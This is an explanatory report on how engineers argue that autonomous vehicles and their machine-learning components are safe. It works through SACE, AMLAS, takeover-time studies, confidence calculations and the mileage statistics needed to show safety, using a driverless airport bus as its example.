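| 1. Operating context | Define what the system may do by itself, where and in what conditions, and describe the situations it will meet |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine the decisions the system makes in those situations and find the choices that could cause harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the whole system must behave to control those scenarios |
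| 4. Safety requirements | Turn that behaviour into requirements for each part of the system |
| 5. Design | Show that the design can meet the requirements, for example through backup components |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for new dangers that the design itself introduces |
| 7. Operation out of context | Show that the system recognises the edge of its operating context and stays safe beyond it |
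| 8. Verification | Test the system, or prove mathematically that a model of it meets the requirements |

Engineers go through the stages repeatedly. In one of SACE's examples, the designers of a passenger shuttle discover at stage 6 that the cameras measuring its distance from the footpath work badly in strong, low sunlight. They then have to change the design, add a requirement or restrict when the shuttle runs. Stage 4 is harder than it sounds because of the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what its specification says. A human driver would usually bridge that gap without noticing.

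The top claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument for this claim has two branches. One covers operation inside the defined context and relies on the safe operating concept. The other covers operation outside that context, including periods when a human has control and occasions when the system leaves the context by accident.

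SACE also requires a confidence argument for the list of hazardous scenarios. Engineers must show that they analysed every relevant decision and the system's interactions with its surroundings, and that evidence such as an independent review or a simulation supports the result. Many of SACE's templates are confidence arguments like this one because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, managing uncertainty is important in autonomous systems.

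The template's top claim for this argument is that the engineers have identified "all hazardous scenarios", although the same guidance accepts that nobody can exhaustively describe the situations on an urban street. Evidence of a careful search doesn't establish that the search found every scenario, so an honest author would have to add one of Toulmin's qualifiers to the claim. SACE addresses some of the remaining doubt by asking for systems designed to cope with events nobody foresaw. It recommends backup components of different kinds, since identical ones are likely to fail in the same way.

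### Three stages applied to the bus

At stage 1, the operator writes an operational domain model, which for road vehicles is usually called an operational design domain. It might specify the service road, speeds up to 30 kilometres an hour, and rain but not snow. In SACE's example of a shuttle in a pedestrian area, the category "people" is too coarse, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations that engineers have to analyse. The operator also has to include things unconnected with the bus's task, such as a runaway baggage trolley.

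In Stage 2, the engineers examine one decision at a time. They compare what is in the road with what the software has registered, and work out the result of each possible action. The table below adapts SACE's analysis of an indoor robot.

| Person in the road? | Software registers a person? | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | No collision, but the bus may block the road |
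| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Continue at full speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brake hard | Standing passengers may fall, or a vehicle behind may hit the bus |
| No | No | Continue at full speed | Safe |

In the second row, the software's perception of the scene is correct, but the bus still hits somebody. SACE therefore describes a hazardous scenario by the situation and the decision, for example "the bus is on its route, a child steps out, and the bus keeps its speed". Mistaken perception is one possible cause of such a scenario.

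At stage 3, the operator writes the safe operating concept, whose requirements describe the behaviour of the whole bus rather than of its brakes or cameras. One requirement might be that the bus must always be able to stop within the road it can detect to be clear. The old brake test, in which a full bus stops within 12 metres from 30 kilometres an hour, is still useful here. If the computer takes half a second to respond, the bus travels another 4 metres before braking, so it needs up to 16 metres in all. That is acceptable when the sensors have a clear view for 25 metres. If a parked van could hide a child until the bus is 10 metres away, the bus has to slow down beforehand. At 20 kilometres an hour it would need about 8 metres in all, assuming that it brakes equally hard.

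The safe operating concept can also include a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which the system may operate after something has gone wrong. SACE suggests that a shuttle whose long-range sensors fail continue to a safe place, slowly enough for its short-range sensors, so that its passengers aren't stranded on the road.

### Leaving the operating context

The airport can allow the bus to run in rain and forbid it to run in snow, but it cannot control the weather. At stage 7, the engineers have to show that the bus will detect when it is leaving its operating context and will remain safe if it does.

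The boundary can be difficult to recognise. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot in heavy rain that turns to sleet and then snow, with no clear moment when conditions become unacceptable. Some limits also have to be measured indirectly. A car may have no instrument that reports rainfall in the units its designers used, but it can treat the fastest automatic wiper setting as a warning, provided the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the permitted limit. Engineers also need to prevent the system from switching rapidly in and out of autonomous operation when conditions fluctuate around the boundary.

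When the system is outside its context, it follows a minimum risk strategy. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its context by rising, but a bus caught in a snowstorm has no such way back and may have to drive slowly to a lay-by or hand over to a person. The engineers choose the strategy by imagining what could happen outside the context. As SACE acknowledges, they can analyse only what they can imagine, so this branch of the argument has the same weakness as the list of hazards.

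### What SACE leaves out

SACE covers only work done before release, although its top claim covers the system's whole operational life. The operator must therefore provide the remaining support for that claim by monitoring and maintaining the bus in service. The guidance considers how a system interacts with others around it but does not address the additional problems of several systems working together. It also leaves the safety of machine-learning components to a companion document, AMLAS.

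Legal and ethical questions, including what "sufficiently safe" should mean, are also outside its scope, so the airport could complete all eight stages and still have to defend the safety threshold it started with. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British Law Commission consultation that offered three standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. They also observe that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it.

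Other gaps concern the evidence. Hodge and colleagues, who also work at York, note that SACE encourages engineers to cover the range of scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their approach was imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs, and that people had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE.

### Supplement or replace?

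McDermid and colleagues, several of whom helped write SACE, maintain that autonomy does not "subvert" established safety processes, which need additions rather than replacement. Existing methods support this view well. Engineers have long used HAZOP, a technique that applies guidewords such as "more" and "less" to each part of a design to find what could go wrong. For a camera system, "less" can mean that the software detects fewer objects than are present. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, similarly combine existing automotive, aviation and military standards into a framework for driverless vehicles. They wrote it at Edge Case Research, which advises developers of such vehicles.

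In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University call established assurance mechanisms "not fit for purpose" for autonomous systems based on AI. The navy certifies that equipment is safe to operate and separately trains people to operate it safely, much as a British motorist needs a roadworthiness certificate for the car and a driving licence. Neither process fully covers an autonomous ship, because the usual software certification cannot assess its judgement and the organisations that train sailors have no expertise in checking the data used to train a computer.

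As a remedy, they propose a third kind of approval, confirming that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". It would be provisional at first and become full only after extensive satisfactory use. It would supplement the existing approvals, which would still cover the hardware, the conventional software and the crew. They based the proposal on a literature review and interviews, and were still validating it when they wrote. They make a reasonable case that nobody is responsible for checking a machine's judgement, but they do not show that the older engineering methods have failed.

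Koopman and Widen want to redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which acceptable risk is only one. In their example, a system halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Its net risk is lower, but many people would reject it. They would also remove the words that limit a safety case to a given operating environment, so that a company could not ignore what happens outside it.

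SACE keeps those words and adds a branch for operation outside the context, so a company that follows it conscientiously should achieve much the same result. Koopman and Widen reply that companies concerned mainly with compliance will read a definition in whatever way costs them least, which is a reasonable fear after the Nimrod. Yet they too say they want to avoid breaking existing safety engineering practice.

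The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, and McDermid and colleagues are largely right about engineering methods. Their argument is weaker for rules that assume a driver. Under ISO 26262, engineers decide how rigorously to treat a hazard partly by rating its controllability, which usually means how easily the driver could prevent harm. Without a driver, that rating loses its usual meaning, and someone has to replace or redefine it.

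### When can a safety case count on a person?

The airport might prefer to keep a human supervisor on board or in a control room. SACE allows a system to hand over to a human, but Hawkins and colleagues list several difficulties. Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and people do it badly. Supervisors' driving skills fade without practice, yet those skills are most likely to be needed in difficult conditions. A supervisor who misunderstands what the bus is doing may override a safe decision or be unsure who is in control.

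*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, mostly about cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. One analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 kilometres an hour, the bus would travel about 23 metres in 2.72 seconds, or 165 metres in 19.79 seconds, and then need another 12 metres to stop.

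Averages are a poor basis for a safety case because some drivers need much longer than most to take over. A fixed warning time that suits the typical driver will be too short for slower ones. Warning everybody much earlier only partly solves this, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. Simulator results may also differ from results on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers.

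These figures measure how long drivers take to begin responding. Researchers typically count a response as begun when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than a tenth. Regaining proper control takes longer. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steady their steering, long enough for the bus to travel almost 300 metres.

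Evidence from ordinary roads is less common. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines recordings from drivers using assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watch. In 2,031 cases, the system disengaged while the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

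The recordings show that danger often continues to grow for a moment after a person takes control, even when that person was already supposed to be watching. For takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. This does not prove that the drivers made matters worse. They tended to intervene when a gap was already shrinking, and it might have shrunk further without them. The recordings also include only takeovers that happened, so they cannot show how often a driver should have intervened and did not.

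Koopman and Widen give an example of drivers not intervening in time. US regulators investigated a driver-assistance system after at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, which caused 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern of losses rather than a specific reproducible fault. The system did not keep drivers from using it outside its intended conditions, and it did too little to make them watch the road. McDermid and colleagues suspect that sharing control in this way may be riskier than giving the machine more autonomy, though this is their judgement rather than a measured result.

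A safety case can more reasonably rely on a person when there is time to think. If the bus has stopped in front of a fallen branch, a supervisor in the control room can take several minutes to decide whether it may drive around, but the same supervisor could not be relied on to react in time if a child steps out 15 metres ahead. For anything urgent, the operator would need to measure how quickly the people who will do the job can take over late in an uneventful shift, and include the slowest times. It would also need to show what the bus does if nobody responds.

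The bus would usually stop, and the operator would then have to consider what it might be blocking. Supervisors may also lose contact with many vehicles at once. In San Francisco, a long line of robotaxis once stopped in the street, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network.

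## Why does machine learning weaken the link between requirements and evidence?

Engineers who write a program by hand can trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and then to the tests of those lines. The driverless bus needs a neural network to find people in camera images, and a network has no such lines. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, using a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. They can measure how often it is right, but they can't point to the part that recognises children.

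### How engineers argue that ordinary software is safe

Software safety standards differ a good deal in their details. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), looked for what they have in common and arrived at principles that, in their view, hold in every industry and on every project. There are four, plus one that governs the rest, hence the name "4+1". Suppose the airport replaces the switch on the bus doors with a small program. The principles would apply to it like this:

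| Principle | For the door program |
|---|---|
| 1. Engineers define safety requirements that cover the software's contribution to hazards | The program must not send power to the wheels unless both doors are shut |
| 2. The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down | "Shut" becomes "both sensors have read *closed* for a tenth of a second" |
| 3. The software satisfies the requirements | Two sensors with two readings each give four combinations, and a tester tries them all |
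| 4. Engineers find and control hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces | If the program freezes, a separate timer cuts the power |
| +1. Confidence in the other four is in proportion to the risk | A second engineer checks the work independently |

Engineers often draw this process as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole system to its smallest parts, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirements at the same height. Suppliers also depend on this process because a precise specification lets them build their part separately. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites Koopman's argument that because machine learning is probabilistic rather than rigorous, it breaks the V-model.

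Safety engineers run into trouble with a learned component as soon as they try to write its requirement. Probability can't be the whole problem, since they have long worked with failure rates for relays and valves.

### A requirement that nobody can finish writing

The first principle is manageable for the bus as a whole, which must not hit people. To satisfy the second, engineers have to turn that requirement into something the detector's developers can build and test, and they struggle to define "person". Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that a pedestrian in an image is an emergent phenomenon, one that nobody could predict from the separate pixels. People recognise each other in raincoats, wheelchairs and carnival costumes but can't write down the rule they use, which is why developers turn to machine learning. The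 labelled pictures take the place of that rule, so whoever chose and labelled them has largely written the specification.

The semantic gap between what designers intend and what they specify is hard to close. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attribute the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions to a machine that doesn't understand their context. For example, a bus driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it, but few specifications for a person detector include this cue.

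A detector can therefore be dangerous in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose the labelling instructions describe a person as somebody standing, walking or sitting. The labellers leave a man who has collapsed in the road unmarked, so the network learns to ignore him and the test counts the missing detection as correct. This is insufficient specification, and more tests against the same labels will not reveal it. If the labellers do mark people in dark coats but the network misses many of them at dusk, the problem is insufficient performance. Testers can measure it, and developers may be able to reduce it with more pictures or a better camera.

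The requirement also needs a numerical target. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn that traditional ways of setting safety requirements may not suit learned components. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), aviation guidance does not settle how to derive a model's performance requirements from the aircraft's safety targets.

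The bus example shows why that step is hard. Suppose people step in front of the bus 200 times a year, and the detector finds the person in 99.5 per cent of test images. If it got only one image of each person, it would miss about one person a year. But the camera takes several images a second. If errors were independent, the detector would miss a person in three successive images about once in eight million encounters. Independence is unlikely, because a grey coat against a wet road is nearly as hard to see in the third image as in the first. The true rate lies somewhere between these extremes, and tests on separate images can't establish what it is.

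### What a test result is evidence of

For the third principle, the door program's tester tried every case, but the detector's developers have to argue from a sample because nobody can try every image.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, write the requirement as a contract. For every input that satisfies the assumptions *A*, such as a clean lens and daylight, the model's output must satisfy the guarantee *G*. Since no model manages this every time, they ask instead for a high enough probability of success:

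> (total probability of inputs that satisfy *A* and for which *G* holds) ÷ (total probability of inputs that satisfy *A*) ≥ acceptance criterion

The probability of an input is how often it turns up in service. Developers can't calculate the left-hand side, because they don't know those probabilities and can't tell from a photograph whether the bus would have hurt anybody. They calculate a substitute instead, often recall, which is the share of people in the test images that the detector finds.

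Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. Here, the unknown is how far the measured rate is from the real one, and the difference can be large. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 images of people, 9,900 taken in daylight and 100 at dusk. If the detector finds the person in 9,890 of the daylight images and 80 of the dusk images, its recall is 99.7 per cent. If 30 per cent of the bus's encounters with people in winter happen at dusk, recall in service falls to about 94 per cent, even though the detector has not changed and the test report contains no mistakes. Methods such as *CUBICS* (2026) estimate performance separately for each situation, which helps with the situations that somebody has thought to distinguish.

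A brake test covers only a sample of cases, but physics connects its results to cases that nobody tried. A bus that stops within 12 metres from 30 kilometres an hour will need less room from 25. Neural networks have no comparable law, and a small change in an image can reverse the network's answer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider testing insufficient by itself. Conventional assurance combines testing with a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, and they think such an understanding is infeasible for machine learning.

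This may be too pessimistic for simple cases. Burton and Herd describe earlier work in which researchers made a convincing and comprehensive argument for a simple learned function. The researchers used a simpler learning technique than a deep network and relied on properties of the model and its surroundings that they could establish with high certainty. A bus that must recognise people outdoors has few such properties.

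The fourth principle, about hazards that the software itself introduces, is harder to satisfy because engineers can't usefully read a neural network. A reviewer can find where the door program might freeze by reading its code. But if the detector has learned to expect people mainly at zebra crossings, because most of its training pictures showed them there, no line of code shows this to a reviewer. Repairs are also more likely to affect other behaviour. An engineer can correct the door program by editing a few lines and repeating the tests they affect, whereas teaching the detector about wheelchairs means adding pictures and retraining it, which can change its answers for images without wheelchairs.

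### Why integrity levels fit badly

The "plus one" principle requires more confidence where the software could do more harm. Most standards apply it through integrity levels. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers rate the risk from a malfunction, derive a safety integrity level (SIL) between 1 and 4, and use the standard's tables to choose development and testing techniques for that level.

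Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why it is difficult to add tables for machine learning to the standards. The new techniques should be as effective as the existing ones at the same level, but the standards don't specify how effective those are. IEC 61508 sets target failure probabilities, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. The standard treats every software fault as systematic, a mistake that engineers should avoid or remove, and gives it no probability.

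If engineers did apply the numerical targets to machine learning, few models would meet the strictest. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. The best of those rates is ten times worse than the most lenient SIL 4 target. However, the rates date from 2022, and an error on one image is not the same as a failure of the whole safety function.

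Adler and Klaes propose replacing the tables with an argument. Developers would first show that they had used learned models only where conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and then that they had limited the consequences of those models' mistakes, for instance with plausibility checks. For each model, they would argue that its failure probability is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a stated target. On the bus, this would keep machine learning out of the door program and might add a simple laser scanner that stops the bus for any large object, whether or not it is a person.

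### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

York's guidance for learned components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), takes a similar approach. Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, present it as a journal article. It has six stages, and each produces a part of the safety argument:

1. Set the scope, including what the wider system needs from the component.
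2. Turn those needs into requirements that developers can measure, for performance and for robustness to changes in the input.
3. Justify the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model with data that the developers did not use.
6. Show that it still works once installed in the system.

The third stage has no real equivalent in the argument for the door program. It restores part of the link between requirements and evidence, because much of the specification is in the data and the safety case now has to justify that data. The bus operator would have to explain why the data includes only 100 pictures taken at dusk, and who decided what counts as a person. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety argument,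 built from such patterns, for the object detector in an automated parking system. The argument has separate branches for the data, the design and training of the network, and the test results.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, one step short of a full international standard, and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data through a defined life cycle, collect evidence, and combine all this in an assurance argument that they maintain after release.

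Developers who follow either document know what they have to justify but may not know when they have justified it well enough. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, found no consensus in industry or research on which methods are sufficient. At a workshop Adler and Klaes held, participants worried that two auditors could read the same argument and reach different verdicts. People with a strong background in both safety and data science are also extremely rare.

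### How much is 99.5 per cent worth?

One attempt to measure how much evidence a test result provides uses subjective logic, a form of probability that represents ignorance separately. The following example comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024).

A detector must have a recall of at least 98 per cent. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, so its measured recall is 99.5 per cent. But this figure depends on the accuracy of the labels, and reviewers find that 997 of the 1,000 they check are correct. It also depends on how well the test images represent the conditions of use, which the supplier puts at 99.5 per cent without supporting evidence.

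Subjective logic turns each piece of evidence into an opinion with three parts that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* results in favour and *s* against:

> belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
>
> disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
>
> uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a convention that represents complete ignorance before any evidence, and it matters less as results accumulate. The supplier's figure has no counts behind it, so somebody has to choose an opinion to represent it. A belief of 99 per cent with 1 per cent uncertainty gives an average of 99.5 per cent, which reproduces the published result.

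Herd and Burton combine the opinions with an operation called trust discounting. They multiply the belief and disbelief about recall by the belief that the labels are correct, and then by the belief that the images are representative. The remainder becomes uncertainty, because a test with a wrong label gives the operator no evidence either way.

| Opinion about | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
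|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, from the tests | 99.50% | 0.50% | under 0.01% |
| Correct labels | 99.50% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| Representative images | 99.00% | 0% | 1.00% |
| Recall, after both discounts | 98.01% | 0.49% | 1.50% |

To produce a single estimate, the method normally counts half of the uncertainty as success, which gives 98.01 plus 0.75, or 98.76 per cent. Multiplying 99.5, 99.7 and 99.5 per cent gives slightly less, 98.71 per cent, because multiplication treats every doubtful case as a miss.

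Both estimates are above the 98 per cent target. The advantage of the more elaborate method is that an opinion also corresponds to a range of plausible values, described by a curve called a beta distribution, and this range widens as uncertainty grows. An operator would have an uncertainty of 1.5 per cent after only about 131 trustworthy tests, so the doubts about labels and images have made the original 40,000 worth only about that many. The 95 per cent interval now reaches down to about 96.3 per cent, well below the target.

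An operator who looked only at the estimate would release the detector, but one who required the lower bound to meet the target would not. Another million tests on the same sort of images would hardly raise the lower bound, because almost none of the uncertainty comes from the number of tests. If the labels were the only source of doubt, the bound would be about 98.2 per cent and the detector would just pass. The decision therefore depends on the supplier's unsupported figure, and the operator would gain most from comparing the test images with recordings from the actual route. Rechecking more labels would also help, since a margin of 0.2 percentage points is thin.

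The decimals are only rough, because counting half of the uncertainty as success and using 2 in the formulas are both conventions. Herd and Burton say that researchers still have to check how well the resulting ranges match real statistical uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, say that the method does not replace probability theory. In their example, a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, and they added uncertainty to account for doubts about data quality.

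Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from earlier confidence measures, which is a good reason not to decide a release on 96.3 per cent alone. Those results are a weaker objection to using the method to find out which doubt matters most. The supplier's figure would be suspect under any formula.

Trust discounting also ignores what the system does when an assumption fails. Herd and colleagues add this by dividing the argument into two claims: that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do, and that the system copes when they don't. They combine the two according to how likely the assumptions are to hold. In ordinary probabilities:

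> P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

Suppose the bus's lens is clean in 99 encounters out of 100, and the detector finds the person 99.5 per cent of the time with a clean lens. When the lens is dirty, a monitor notices and stops the bus 60 per cent of the time. The bus then responds safely in 99.1 per cent of all encounters. A monitor that worked 95 per cent of the time would raise this to nearly 99.5 per cent. That is a bigger gain than would come from improving the detector's recall on a clean lens from 99.5 to 99.8 per cent.

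### One network from camera to steering wheel

All these methods need a component whose output testers can compare with the right answer. Developers train an end-to-end driving model as a whole, often on recordings of human drivers, to turn camera images into steering and braking commands or a path for the next few seconds. A good engineering reason for this design is that the model can use details nobody thought to specify. In a modular design, engineers decide what the detector passes to the planner. If they provide only for "person, 15 metres, moving left", the planner gets no information that the person is looking at a phone.

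With an end-to-end model, engineers can still write requirements for the whole bus, but they can't divide them among perception, prediction and planning and collect evidence for each. The earlier analysis of the bus's decisions recorded whether the software had registered a person, but an end-to-end model's commands alone don't show this. If the bus stops near a child, it may have registered the child or reacted to a shadow, so engineers have no recall figure to discount. They have to rely much more on how the whole vehicle performs, and for rare accidents that can mean enormous test distances.

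Developers can train an end-to-end network to output a list of the objects it detects as well as its driving commands, which gives them something to test. The list helps them find faults, but it is weaker evidence than a detector's output in a modular design, where the planner relies only on that output. An end-to-end network could list a child correctly and still choose its path without using the list.

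Burton and McDermid left end-to-end learning out of their 2023 proposals for regulating automated driving, saying it raised open issues that needed far more research and public debate. Much of the newer work on measuring confidence still starts from a separate component. Herd and Heinemann apply their 2026 calculations to a cone detector, and *CUBICS* concerns the performance of machine-learning components.

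Bloomfield and Rushby (revised 2025) would trust the learned model less and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes. On the bus, a conventional program could check every command and block any speed at which the bus could not stop within the stretch of road its sensors show to be clear. Engineers could justify that program using the original 4+1 principles and reuse the brake tests, regardless of what the learned model did.

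But the guard has to know which part of the road is clear, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to build a guard that perceives its surroundings without machine learning. A laser scanner might be enough on the airport's service road, where the bus can stop for anything solid. On a busy street, a bus that stopped for every object would block traffic, and a guard that could tell a drifting plastic bag from a toddler would need its own learned detector.

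## How much operating experience would show that a system is safe?

Developers can count a self-driving bus's collisions even if they can't explain how its learned driving model works. If the bus drove far enough without a collision, its record would be evidence about the safety of the whole vehicle, including the model. The rarer the type of accident, the farther the bus would have to drive, and for fatal crashes the distance is enormous.

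### The rule of three

Suppose collisions happen at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of one every *d* kilometres. Divide a drive of *x* kilometres into *n* short stretches. The chance of a collision in each stretch is about *x*/*nd*, so the chance of completing the drive without one is

> (1 − *x*/*nd*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*x*/*d*) as the stretches get shorter

The developer wants to rule out a system that collides more often than once every *d* kilometres. Such a system might still get through the drive by luck, and the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of that:

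> e^(−*x*/*d*) = 0.05, so *x* = *d* × ln 20 ≈ 3*d*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system worse than the target would pass at most one time in twenty. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that such a test does not show the developer how good a system that passed is. They also note that the example in ISO 21448 uses only 67 per cent confidence, for which 1.1*d* is enough.

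*Driving to Safety*, a web page of such calculations, gives a German rate for 2019 of 513 injuries per billion kilometres, or one every 1.95 million kilometres. To show that its bus does about twice as well, with at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions that injure somebody, the airport would need to run it for about 11.5 million kilometres without such a collision. At 200 kilometres a day, that would take 158 years.

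A single collision makes the requirement longer still:

| Collisions allowed | Distance needed | If *d* is 3.85 million km | Chance that a system twice as safe as required passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0*d* | 11.5 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7*d* | 18.3 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3*d* | 24.2 million km | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5*d* | 40.5 million km | 57% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. If a developer plans for 3*d*, has a collision and then carries on to 4.7*d*, a system that only just misses the target gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The last column shows that the shortest test fails most systems that are twice as good as they need to be, so a developer who chooses it should either have a much better system than that or expect to start again.

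### Fatal crashes

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

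Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, and chance alone commonly moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven. The paper criticises RAND and others for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. Correcting that would increase the distance by about 9 per cent, which hardly affects the conclusion.

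A single component has to meet a stricter target than the whole vehicle. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers travel at least 250 million kilometres per death, and adds that perception errors can account for only part of the acceptable risk because other things also go wrong. If a developer allowed perception a tenth of that risk, the required distance would rise from 750 million to 7.5 billion kilometres.

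### What a large fleet has shown

Useful road evidence on common kinds of harm has arrived sooner than these sums once suggested, which was decades away. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, and adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

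| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even 8.8 crashes, the upper end of a standard 95 per cent interval around 3, would be 85 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo needed far fewer than 5 billion miles to show a difference because the difference is so large.

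Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has had the method peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The current figures include a debatable allowance for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32 per cent of all their injury crashes. Without this allowance, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk ones. *Approach for a Reliability Proof of Autonomous Vehicles Compared to Human Drivers*, by Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, who work outside Waymo, instead uses the records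 of human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

The evidence is stronger for some types of crash than for others. Human drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, and Waymo's cars had 7. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, they are 13 and 9, a difference that could be due to chance.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion about fatal crashes alone, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. Its mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths and is based on a national average that includes freeways. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven little, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates for them. The cities where Waymo operates get hardly any snow. Waymo's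 figures also count only crashes, so they would not include a fire engine delayed by a robotaxi in its way.

A good average can also hide a danger to one group, as in Koopman and Widen's example of pedestrian deaths. Burton therefore argues that developers must show that their cars follow safe driving principles in all foreseeable circumstances, as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Getting by with less driving

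A developer collects fleet records after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, call this the "approval trap": a developer who treats the car as a black box needs a large fleet and many years to show that it is reasonably safe. Researchers have proposed several solutions, each of which replaces some of the driving with an assumption.

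The rule of three ignores anything known about the car before it was driven. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take account of earlier design work and testing. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the analyst makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

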